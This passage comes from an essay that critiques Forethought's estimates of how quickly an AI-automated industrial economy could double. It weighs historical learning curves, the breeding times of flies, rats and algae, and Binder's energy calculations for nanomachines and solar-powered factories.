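Past learning curves may also measure the wrong kind of progress. A product can get cheaper because factories need fewer workers to make it, and that would hardly speed up an economy where labour is nearly free. Much of the cost-cutting in American industry since 1947 came from saving labour. Engineers in an automated economy would try to save capital instead, and highly capable AI might learn more from each doubling than people do, as another reader of Forethought's note suggested. We can't tell from the historical curves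 how large either effect would be.

### Flies, rats and machine tools

Forethought uses living things to estimate an upper limit on speed. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines, so Forethought looks at animals with brains, which can respond to their surroundings in more complicated ways. In good conditions, a population of fruit flies can double in days and one of rats in about six weeks. Forethought concludes from these examples that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

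The comparison shows that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. But flies and rats don't make machine tools, and they eat sugar, fat and protein that other organisms have already made. A colony of flies living on fruit has low closure because it can't grow the fruit. The fastest algae double within a few hours using only light, water and simple nutrients, but they can't generate electricity or build a bridge.

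Forethought recognises that self-copying machines would be useful only if they could eventually make all the machines in a modern economy. It suggests that the self-copying machines might have something like instincts that make them stop copying themselves and start building more complex machines, or that AI might direct them, but it doesn't offer a design. Until someone has a design, breeding times are weak evidence about how fast industry could grow, for the same reason that Hamburger and colleagues warned about "rabbit rates".

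The same caution applies to nanotechnology, which would build things with machines on the scale of molecules. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for weekly doubling times and treat atomically precise manufacturing as the last of three phases of an industrial explosion. Binder's energy calculation gives some idea of what would limit the speed of doubling. Nanomachines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need batteries and cables, so their doubling time would still be weeks. Binder can't rule out energy production doubling in several days if the nanomachines did all their work beside the panels that powered them.

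Forethought's own extrapolation goes further, suggesting that learning curves would bring the doubling time below a day before robots ran out of room on Earth. The fastest of Binder's solar designs, which has no storage or long-distance transmission, would take at least nine days to double once factories and lags are included.
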